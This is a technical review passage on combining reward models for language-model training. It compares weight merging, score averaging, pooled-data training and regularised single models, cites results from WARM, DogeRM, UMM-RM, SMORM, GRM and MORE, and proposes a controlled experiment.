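Merging reward models by averaging their weights can easily go wrong. Suppose two models compute the same score, 2 × accuracy − length, using two internal units. In one model the first unit measures accuracy and the second measures length, and in the other the order is reversed. Averaging their scores changes nothing. Averaging their weights produces two identical units, each measuring half of accuracy plus half of length, and gives both an output weight of 0.5. The merged score is 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × length,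 so the merged model rewards length, which both original models penalised.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually avoid this problem, because their units start in the same order and fine-tuning changes them only slightly. If the differences are small enough, the merged model's score is close to the average of the members' scores. Ramé and colleagues merged two reward models in many proportions and found that each merged model was at least as accurate as the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions. Merging networks trained from scratch doesn't preserve accuracy in this way, even if they start from the same random values.

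### WARM on unfamiliar summaries and wrong labels

All the members in these experiments learned from the same comparisons of summaries, labelled by PaLM-L, a large Google language model. They differed in the order of the examples, in training settings such as the learning rate, and in which checkpoint of an earlier fine-tuning run they started from. GPT-3 models wrote the training summaries. For the out-of-distribution test, Ramé and colleagues kept the summarization task but used 92,000 comparisons between summaries written by PaLM models.

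Merging two models gave about the same accuracy on these summaries as averaging their scores, and higher accuracy than either model alone. The gains were larger when the two models differed more, but they were always small, with accuracies ranging only from about 75.8% to 76.5%.

The two kinds of averaging differed more clearly when Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels. The merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the averaged scores did. It was slightly less accurate on correctly labelled training pairs, about equal on new pairs of the same kind, and better on the out-of-distribution summaries, though again by less than a point.

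Their explanation uses a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns some features and misses others. If a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, averaging the scores multiplies its strength by p. Averaging the weights multiplies its strength by p in each layer, so by p² overall. A feature learned in every run keeps its full strength under both methods, while one learned in a fifth of the runs falls to 0.2 of its strength under score averaging and 0.04 under weight averaging. The features needed to memorise a wrong label tend to be ones that few runs learn.

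The same effect could harm a mixed-data ensemble. If only one of five members has learned to mark down wrong drug doses, because only its dataset contained medical questions, weight averaging would weaken that knowledge just as it weakens noise. The squares probably exaggerate the loss in real models, where the two kinds of averaging gave such similar accuracy. Ramé and colleagues suggest merging reward models trained on different datasets, for instance from different groups of annotators, but did not try it.

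Merging improved the policies more than these accuracies suggest. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained against a merger of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. Merging ten models instead of six delayed the eventual decline in quality but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. Merging two models also gave better policies than averaging their scores. To save compute, the researchers tested score averaging only with two models, so the 79.4% is not evidence that merging six models beats averaging their scores. PaLM-L judged the comparisons and had also labelled the training data, so any bias in its labels would have counted as quality.

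### What merging gives up

Merging requires members to have a common starting point, which rules out some of the most useful differences between them. At most model sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues got better ensembles from members with different pretraining, which cannot be merged in this way. BayesianRouter's four reward models cannot be merged this way either, because they have different architectures. Merging also does not remove errors that all members share. If every member favours long summaries, the merged model will probably favour them too, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge.

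A merged model also returns a single score, which hides any disagreement between the members. If three members would score a response 2.1, −1.0 and 0.4, the merged model returns something near 0.5, as it would if all three had scored it 0.5. The developer can no longer take the minimum, penalise the variance or send contested responses to an annotator. This may matter little for the reward itself, since the plain mean did about as well as the cautious rules with larger members. A developer who keeps the original models can still run them on a small sample of the policy's responses to look for disagreement.

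### Adding domain knowledge without preference data

The models to be merged don't all have to be reward models. Preference data for a specialised field is expensive, because experts have to make the comparisons, whereas language models fine-tuned for mathematics or code are freely available. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged such a model into a reward model that shared its pretraining:

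merged = λ × domain model + (1 − λ) × reward model

They applied this to the transformer layers and to the vectors for tokens in both models' vocabularies, and kept the reward model's scoring head. The reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on UltraFeedback. MetaMath and MAmmoTH are models fine-tuned for mathematics. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench categories with λ = 0.35. Chat-Hard contains conversations with deliberately misleading wrong answers.

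| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.2 | 78.9 | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| Merged with a code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 |

Merging raised accuracy on mathematics by up to 17 points. Merging with MetaMath also improved best-of-16 answer selection on school mathematics problems, raising accuracy from 35.3% to 40.7%. On programming problems, merging with the code model changed nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how few problems had a correct program among the 16.

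Outside mathematics and code, accuracy held steady on Chat but fell by 2 to 3 points on Chat-Hard and by about 1 point on Safety. Lin and colleagues consider these losses insignificant, but they occurred in all three merged models, and the original model was already below chance in both categories. Merging with MetaMath, a mathematics model, improved accuracy on code more than merging with the code model did, so part of the gains may come from a general ability to follow reasoning rather than knowledge of one domain.

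The result held for a second reward model, built on Mistral. Its mathematics accuracy rose from 55.0% to 85.0%, while its code accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.6%. Mixing in both the mathematics and code models, with weights of 0.2 each, kept most of both gains. A λ that is too large ruins the reward model, and Lin and colleagues recommend values from 0.2 to 0.5, chosen on a small set of labelled pairs from the domain. Training the reward model further on the same pairs hardly helped on other tests.

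Only one of DogeRM's components was trained on preference data, so DogeRM is not a mixed-data ensemble. The domain model helps the merged network recognise a correct derivation, but the criterion for a better answer still comes from UltraFeedback. The method could therefore help when a reward model fails because the text is unfamiliar, but it cannot supply a different criterion, such as the one that separates Anthropic's Harmless data from its Helpful data. Lin and colleagues did not use the merged models for reinforcement learning.

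### Training experts and then merging them

Fu and Xue create the members inside one network and merge them afterwards. Their method, UMM-RM, has four steps:

1. Start from a language model that can follow instructions. In each layer to be expanded, make eight copies, called experts, of the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.
2. Designate one copy as the shared expert, which is active for every token. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token.
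3. Train the whole network on preference data. The shared expert always contributes with a weight of 0.75, and the chosen experts divide the remaining 0.25.
4. Average the eight experts' weights into one feed-forward part. The shared expert again counts for 0.75. The other seven have weights that add up to 0.25, which the developer tunes on 1,000 of the training comparisons with everything else frozen.

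The finished model has the size and speed of an ordinary reward model. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary model and four hours for an ensemble of four models.

The last step may have little effect. Tuning starts from equal weights and runs for at most 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. If the optimiser is Adam, the kind used elsewhere in the paper, each underlying parameter could move by only about 0.02. That would leave the seven weights within about 4% of one another and the merge close to a fixed average.

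Fu and Xue tested the method against overoptimisation by running 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty and scoring the policies with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. With the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama as the base, the gold score under an ordinary reward model rose early and then collapsed. Under UMM-RM, the score peaked higher and then declined, but finished well above the ordinary model's. The UMM-RM versions trained with four or six active experts also generally scored higher than an ensemble of four seeds and a WARM average of three models.

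A language model, GPT-4.1 nano, then compared the trained policies' answers. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that UMM-RM's policy won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Opponent's reward | Four active experts | Six active experts |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 30.6 won, 23.9 lost | 36.4 won, 21.3 lost |
| Four seeds, mean | 11.8 won, 17.1 lost | 22.0 won, 17.6 lost |
| Four seeds, minimum | 27.0 won, 9.6 lost | 28.3 won, 11.5 lost |
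| Four seeds, variance penalty | 16.5 won, 9.6 lost | 23.9 won, 13.7 lost |

The plain mean of four reward models trained with different seeds was the strongest of the methods compared with UMM-RM, and it beat the UMM-RM version with four active experts. UMM-RM therefore has a modest advantage over a seed ensemble, but it takes a quarter of the compute to run.

Merging did not always make the reward safer to optimise. With six active experts, the gold score peaked and then fell for the merged model, but generally kept rising for the unmerged network. The result also depended on the shared expert's weight. At 0.1, the policy overoptimised the reward. At 0.9, the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings, while 0.5 ended higher than the default of 0.75.

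The accuracy results are harder to interpret because the ordinary reward models were so weak. One based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 44.6% on held-out pairs from Anthropic Helpful after training on 10,000 pairs from that dataset. UMM-RM raised this to 54.8%, which is still far below the 66.8% that Zeng and colleagues reached by ordinary training of a Pythia model of the same size on 17,106 pairs.

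All eight experts were trained on the same preference dataset, although the router sent them different tokens. Fu and Xue drew the policy's prompts from the same collection as the preference data, so only the responses could shift away from the training distribution.

### One backbone, two kinds of preference data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, come closest to combining different preference data in one model. Their model, SMORM, has two heads on one backbone. The preference head learns from ordinary comparisons, taken from either Skywork80K or Unified-Feedback. The attribute head learns to predict separate ratings of single responses, as ArmoRM does. These come from HelpSteer2, which people rated, or from UltraFeedback. Training minimises

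preference loss + squared error of the predicted ratings

and both terms adjust the backbone. At run time a developer can use the preference head, the average of the predicted ratings, or the mean of the two.

A preference label records which response won but not why, so a backbone that detects little besides length may fit most of the labels. Such a backbone cannot predict separate ratings for correctness and verbosity, so training the attribute head forces the backbone to represent both. Training on the comparisons also helps the attribute head, which usually has much less data.

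Zhang and colleagues support this with two theorems. One states that, after training, a response's average predicted rating is at least

c × preference score − ε

for constants c and ε, so a high preference score guarantees a certain level of rated quality. The guarantee is weak if ε is large, and it does not fix the order of two responses. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, preference scores of 4 and 2 guarantee average ratings of at least 1 and 0, but the actual ratings could be 1 and 3.

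The other theorem concerns how precisely the data determine the backbone's parameters. Ratings add to the information from comparisons, so the estimates vary less from one training set to another, and both heads should become more accurate. The proof assumes that the network is large enough to fit both kinds of data without bias. Both theorems also assume that higher-rated responses tend to be preferred, so they don't cover datasets that reward opposite things.

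### How the combined model does on unfamiliar data

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the heads on Skywork80K and HelpSteer2, then optimised policies on prompts from Unified-Feedback. They kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appear in Skywork80K, so HelpSteer2 added attribute labels but no new text. For comparison, they trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and combined their scores, forming a small ensemble whose members learned from different kinds of labels.

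In reinforcement learning, this ensemble raised the gold score steadily and outperformed two earlier methods for preventing overoptimisation. In best-of-n, it did worse than the preference model alone because the weak attribute model lowered the combined score. SMORM beat both the ensemble and the preference model in both tests, and its preference head alone did about as well as its two heads together. Sharing a backbone thus let the preference head benefit from the ratings without adding the attribute head's errors to the final score.

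They also measured pairwise accuracy after training on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, with HelpSteer2 for the attribute head. GRM is a single reward model trained to keep its ability to generate text. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are outside the training data. The SMORM figures are for its preference head.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
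|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Three seeds | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| SMORM | 40,000 | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |
| One ordinary model | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three seeds | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| SMORM | 400,000 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

On HHH-Alignment, SMORM beat the three-seed ensemble by 5 to 6 points. On MT-Bench, it led by 2 points with the smaller training set and trailed slightly with the larger one. SMORM was also trained on up to 20,000 human-rated responses that weren't used to train the other models, so these results can't show whether the two-headed design or the extra data made the difference.

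Another experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from the ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained both heads of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, converting its ratings into comparisons for the preference head. Accuracy on RewardBench rose 3.5 points, from 52.9% for an ordinary model to 56.4%. With Skywork80K for one head and HelpSteer2 for the other, it rose 3.8 points, from 65.8% to 69.6%. The improvement evidently did not require a second source of preferences, although models this close to chance don't support firm conclusions.

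Results differ when the ratings are added later. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) replaced the heads of two trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with attribute heads and trained the models further on HelpSteer2. The RewardBench score of Fsfairx, which had not been trained on HelpSteer2 before, rose from 84.4 to 88.3, while that of Skywork, which had, fell from 92.5 to 92.0. When the new head predicted a distribution for each rating instead of a single number, the scores were 89.9 for Fsfairx and 92.9 for Skywork. The new data seems to have mattered more than the new head, though Skywork also had less room to improve.

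## Does a combination beat one model trained on all the data?

A mixed-data ensemble has more members than a single reward model trained on one dataset, and those members are together trained on more kinds of data. A developer can get the wider data without the extra members by training one model on all the datasets pooled together. If this pooled model scores unfamiliar responses as accurately as the ensemble does, any advantage the ensemble has over the one-dataset model comes from the wider data, and the extra members only add computation.

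### Why pooling might be enough

In a model trained on all the data, every comparison can adjust every parameter, so what the model learns about factual mistakes from chat data may help it score summaries. An ensemble member trained only on summaries has to learn about those mistakes from summaries. Joint training on several domains seems to produce some of this transfer in policies. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares joint training with merging single-domain policies. The merged policies mostly solved the same new problems as the policies they came from. Jointly trained policies differed more from the single-domain ones, which the paper attributes to tasks helping one another. Ensemble members also make larger individual errors because each sees only a fraction of the data, and averaging may do no more than offset that increase.

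A pooled model can also do much of a router's work. Suppose dataset i makes up a share s_i of the pool and contains the pair x (a prompt with two responses) with probability D_i(x). Its annotators prefer response A with probability P_i(x). Then the fraction of labels for x in the whole pool that favour A is

(s_1 × D_1(x) × P_1(x) + … + s_k × D_k(x) × P_k(x)) / (s_1 × D_1(x) + … + s_k × D_k(x))

Training pushes a large enough model towards this fraction. The fraction averages the datasets' answers, using the same kind of weights as Mansour and colleagues, so each dataset counts most on the inputs it is most likely to contain. A pair about code gets roughly the code dataset's answer, without the need to train a router. For a pair that none of the datasets could contain, the fraction is zero divided by zero, so the pooled model's score depends on how it generalises, as the ensemble members'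 scores do.

### What separate members make easier

Averaging the scores of separate members blends the conflicting preferences that separate training was meant to keep apart. Suppose two equally large datasets contain the same pair, and 90% of annotators prefer response A in one but only 40% in the other. A pooled model learns a 65% preference for A. Two separate members learn score differences of 2.20 and −0.41, which average 0.90, or a 71% preference for A. But the developer can still change the weights of separate members after training, for instance to suit different users, while a pooled model's weights are fixed by the sizes of the datasets. Keeping preferences apart may not take many members. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, the match with annotators' vote shares stopped improving much at around six members.

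Adding a domain is also easier with an ensemble. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reward models fine-tuned on general data did poorly on legal preferences, and assembled about 39,000 legal comparisons to train a specialist. A developer can add such a specialist to an existing ensemble, but would have to retrain a pooled model and rebalance the datasets.

That balance can be hard to find when training policies, as *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports. Training one policy on two rewards raised its instruction-following score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered its score for calling software tools from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding a third reward restored tool use but lowered instruction following to 0.687. The developers instead trained one policy per reward and merged the weights. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), merged policies performed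 about as well as one trained jointly on the same data, so separate training was more convenient there but didn't improve quality.

### Five datasets, pooled or averaged

Zeng and colleagues came closest to directly comparing the two approaches. They trained one reward model on each of their five datasets and another on the pooled data. For the pooled model, they drew 40,000 comparisons from each dataset, repeating examples from the smaller ones. If the separate models used the same samples, both approaches took about the same compute to train.

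The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on held-out pairs from the five datasets. In the "matching member" column, the model trained on each pair's own dataset scores that pair, as if a router always recognised the dataset. The averages are calculated from the paper's scores for each dataset, and a few differ from its printed averages by up to 0.7 points.

| Base model | Mean of five members | Matching member | Pooled model |
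|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B | 54.9 | 65.5 | 62.6 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 54.8 | 65.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 58.2 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 53.4 | 70.9 | 70.9 |

The pooled model beats the mean of the members by 8 to 18 points. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the members' preferences. Differences in scale probably contribute too, because they averaged raw scores. On WebGPT, the mean of the smallest models was only 53.6% accurate, although four of the five members each reached at least 60% there in the similar experiment with less data. The Harmless member tends to choose the wrong response on WebGPT, and its scores may have varied much more than the others'. Putting the scores on a common scale or leaving that member out could have recovered much of the loss, so the result is stronger evidence against careless averaging than against ensembles.

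The smallest pooled model trails the matching member by 2.9 points, but the gap is gone at 7 billion parameters. The pooled model of that size scores 1.0 point lower than the matching member on Helpful and 2.1 lower on Harmless, but 4.9 higher on WebGPT. A large enough model can evidently learn two opposing standards at once, presumably because the prompts help it identify which one applies. This also limits how much a router could improve on a pooled model, and the routed models of Namgoong and colleagues likewise led one by only 0.3 points.

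However, every test set came from a dataset the pooled model had trained on, so the experiment can't show which approach does better on a new domain.

### Balancing the datasets during training

Pooling made the models overconfident. At 7 billion parameters, the expected calibration error was 5.7% for the pooled model and 3.3% for the matching members. Zeng and colleagues' remedy, called MORE, changes how much each dataset counts in each training step. Every batch contains 16 comparisons from each dataset. For dataset i, the method calculates the gradient g_i, which describes how that dataset's comparisons would change the scoring head. It then finds the weights, none negative and adding up to one, that minimise

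‖w_1 × g_1 + … + w_k × g_k‖²

and multiplies each dataset's loss by its weight. If two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 3, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which stops the second dataset from dominating. If the gradients are equal and opposite, each gets a weight of 0.5 and they cancel, so the head learns nothing from that conflict.

MORE lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error to 4.6% with almost no change in accuracy. Zeng and colleagues also had a policy write four responses to each Helpful or Harmless prompt, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring response. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with MORE's scores in 45% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary pooled model's scores in 32%. The researchers attribute this result to MORE's better calibration. But the choice of response depends only on the order of the four scores, and calibration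 can improve without changing that order, so MORE must also have ranked some of the policy's responses differently. The test did not include an ensemble, and its prompts resembled those used to train both reward models.

### Bigger pools and cleaner labels

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled what they believed was the largest curated pool of preference data to date. They collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The best model trained on those 26 million alone averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, which was lower than even the new 1.7-billion-parameter model's 75.2.

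The amount of data does not explain this result. In tests on an early version of the collection, training on 12 million additional uncurated comparisons did not improve on the initial model. Adding curated comparisons kept improving the model, and about 290,000 were enough to beat the earlier record. Human checking mattered most. In one test, it raised the average score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines, search engines and other tools.

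Curation also removes conflicts between datasets. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the human-checked labels alone. One of their filters keeps a comparison only if its original label agrees with this model and with either a group of language models or the best current reward model. If the checkers value brevity, the filter will probably discard many comparisons from a dataset that rewards detail. In an experimental version, they also trained on the discarded comparisons with the labels reversed, which raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were therefore wrong by the benchmarks' standard, though some may have reflected a different preference.

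Liu and colleagues used several models together to clean the labels before training, rather than to score responses afterwards. They did not compare the result with an ensemble of reward models. However, they found that 16 of the 20 models that scored highest on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so an ensemble built from public models may be less varied than its members' names suggest.

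A single pooled model can also guide training in more than one domain. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the only source of reward for a mix of math and chat prompts. The policy kept the gains from training on math alone and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks. Both domains are common in public preference data, so this did not test the reward model on unfamiliar domains.

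### One regularised model against three ordinary ones

A better training method may also achieve what an ensemble does. A reward model's scoring head usually starts with random values, and early updates can damage the language model's useful features while adapting them to that head. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, developed GRM, one of the models tested against SMORM, to prevent this. They kept the original text-generating head beside the new scoring head and trained both with the loss

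(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

In the version that worked best overall, the second term raises the probability of the preferred response. Like representation anchoring, this term limits how far preference training can change the underlying model.

Yang and colleagues compared GRM with an ensemble built using the method of Coste and colleagues, which consisted of three ordinary reward models that differed only in random seed. They trained every model on Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets, so the experiment compares one model trained on pooled data with an ensemble trained on the same pooled data. The base model was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and all three test sets were outside the training data.

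| Reward model | Comparisons | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 40,000 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Three ordinary models | 40,000 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 40,000 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| One ordinary model | 400,000 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| Three ordinary models | 400,000 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| GRM | 400,000 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 70.8 |

With 40,000 comparisons, GRM beats the ensemble on all three tests. With 400,000, it leads only on HHH-Alignment and is level with the ensemble on the other two. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, GRM's lead over the ensemble on RewardBench also shrank, from 9.1 points to 1.0, as the training data grew. Regularisation thus helps most when data is scarce. A developer could also regularise every member of an ensemble, but the comparison doesn't include that combination.

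GRM also held up better under optimisation. Yang and colleagues trained new reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, then used them to choose among up to 405 responses. With Mistral reward models, the gold score rose by about 1.5 points when GRM chose and about 0.5 when the ordinary model did. Ensembles also helped, especially when they used the minimum of their members' scores, but less than GRM did. In reinforcement learning, the gold score fell early with the ordinary methods but kept rising with GRM. The prompts came from the same collection as the training data.

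Later papers add less evidence against ensembles than they seem to. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes another single-model method, lists an ensemble with the same scores as in the table above, 72.2 on HHH-Alignment and 71.1 on MT-Bench. Zhang and colleagues list the same scores in their comparison with SMORM. All three papers apparently compare their methods with the same ensemble.

### Preparing a model for harder mixtures

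Training a pooled model on a less favourable mixture of its own data can also prepare it for a shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) does this by changing the weights of the comparisons in each batch. It moves a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to those with the highest. In a batch of ten, each comparison starts with a weight of 0.1. At ρ = 0.2, the two comparisons with the lowest loss drop to 0, and the one with the highest loss rises to 0.3.

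Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback and averaged five runs. The RewardBench score rose from 72.3 with ordinary training to 72.9 at ρ = 0.2, a change no larger than the uncertainty. Reasoning improved from 66.8 to 71.4, while Chat-Hard fell from 45.0 to 42.5. The overall score dropped to 61.0 at ρ = 0.4 and to 46.4, below chance, at ρ = 1. One likely reason is that the hardest comparison in a batch is often mislabeled. Reweighting also cannot add a domain missing from the pool. Mandal and colleagues did not test an ensemble.

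Their baseline gives reason to doubt small differences elsewhere. They used the same base model, number of comparisons and training pipeline as Yang and colleagues. Yet their ordinary reward model scored 72.3 on RewardBench, against 68.2 for Yang and colleagues' ordinary model and 71.0 for the three-member ensemble. Details of the setup can evidently matter more than the choice between one model and three.

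### A reward model trained to transfer

*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) optimised policies on domains whose comparisons were left out of training, which none of the experiments above did. It did this for 22 domains: four categories of Amazon reviews and 18 Reddit question-and-answer forums.

Jia's method is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it adapts well to new ones. It repeats two steps:

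1. Pick a training domain and fine-tune a policy on example answers from it, giving each answer the weight e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score.
2. Adjust the reward model so that the resulting policy gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones.

The reward model therefore learns both from the policies it produces and from how well its scores fit the labels. For a new domain, Jia keeps the reward model fixed and runs only the first step.

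On the Reddit forums, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the ones Reddit users had preferred. A policy trained only on example answers won an average of 55.1% of comparisons across the 18 forums. Reinforcement learning with one reward model trained on the pooled data raised this to 60.3%. Jia's method reached 66.9%, with a higher win rate than the pooled model in every forum.

The advantage is harder to interpret partly because the two methods differed in policy training as well as in the reward model. Jia's policies learned from reweighted human answers, while the pooled model's policies learned from answers they generated themselves and so had more opportunity to exploit that model's errors. All the policies also had example answers from the test forum, which a developer may lack for a new domain. Jia did not include an ensemble.

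### Pooled models as members

Developers can both pool data and combine models. *BaseReward* (2025) averages the scores of two reward models with different base models, both trained on the same pool of seven datasets with pictures and text. It then adds a third model, a language model trained only on the pool's text comparisons. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Reward model | Pictures and text | Text only |
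|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Mean of both | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Mean with the text-only member | 82.6 | 82.7 |

Averaging the two pooled models helped on pictures, but on text the average scored slightly below the better of the two. Adding the specialist then raised the text score by 2 points. This gain may be due more to the specialist's different base model than to its narrower data, since *BaseReward* also found that language models judged text better than picture-reading models trained on the same text comparisons. In another test, adding picture comparisons to a model's text comparisons did not improve its score on text.

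### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare both pooled with separate data and one model with several, at equal compute, while optimising a policy on a domain absent from all the training sets. Researchers could run this experiment with five preference datasets, holding out each in turn and training on the other four. With 40,000 comparisons per dataset, they would need the following reward models. Compute is relative to the first row.

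| Reward | Comparisons per model | Training compute | Scoring compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 160,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Four members, one dataset each | 40,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Four members, random quarters of the pool | 40,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Four pooled models with different seeds | 160,000 | 4 | 4 |
| One pooled model, four times as large | 160,000 | 4 | 4 |

The second and third rows use the same amount of data and compute, so any difference between them must come from separating the data by dataset. Comparing the last two rows shows whether several models beat one larger model given equal compute. If the four single-dataset members beat the small pooled model but not the random quarters, the benefit comes from averaging several models, not from the different preferences in their training data.

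All the models of one size should start from the same model, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that even closely related base models produce reward models with different abilities. The pooled models should sample equally from each dataset so that differences in dataset size do not determine the result. Equal sampling is one of the standard baselines in *AutoMixAlign* (2025). The scores of the models within each ensemble need a common zero and scale.

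Researchers would then train a policy against each reward on the held-out dataset's prompts. People following that dataset's labelling instructions should judge the responses, since a gold reward model might share the members' errors. Afrin and Shihab note that different seeds or base models do not guarantee different errors under optimisation, so researchers should also measure the correlation between the members' errors on the trained policy's responses. With five held-out datasets, five kinds of reward and three repetitions, the experiment would take 75 policy training runs, plus human judgements for each.
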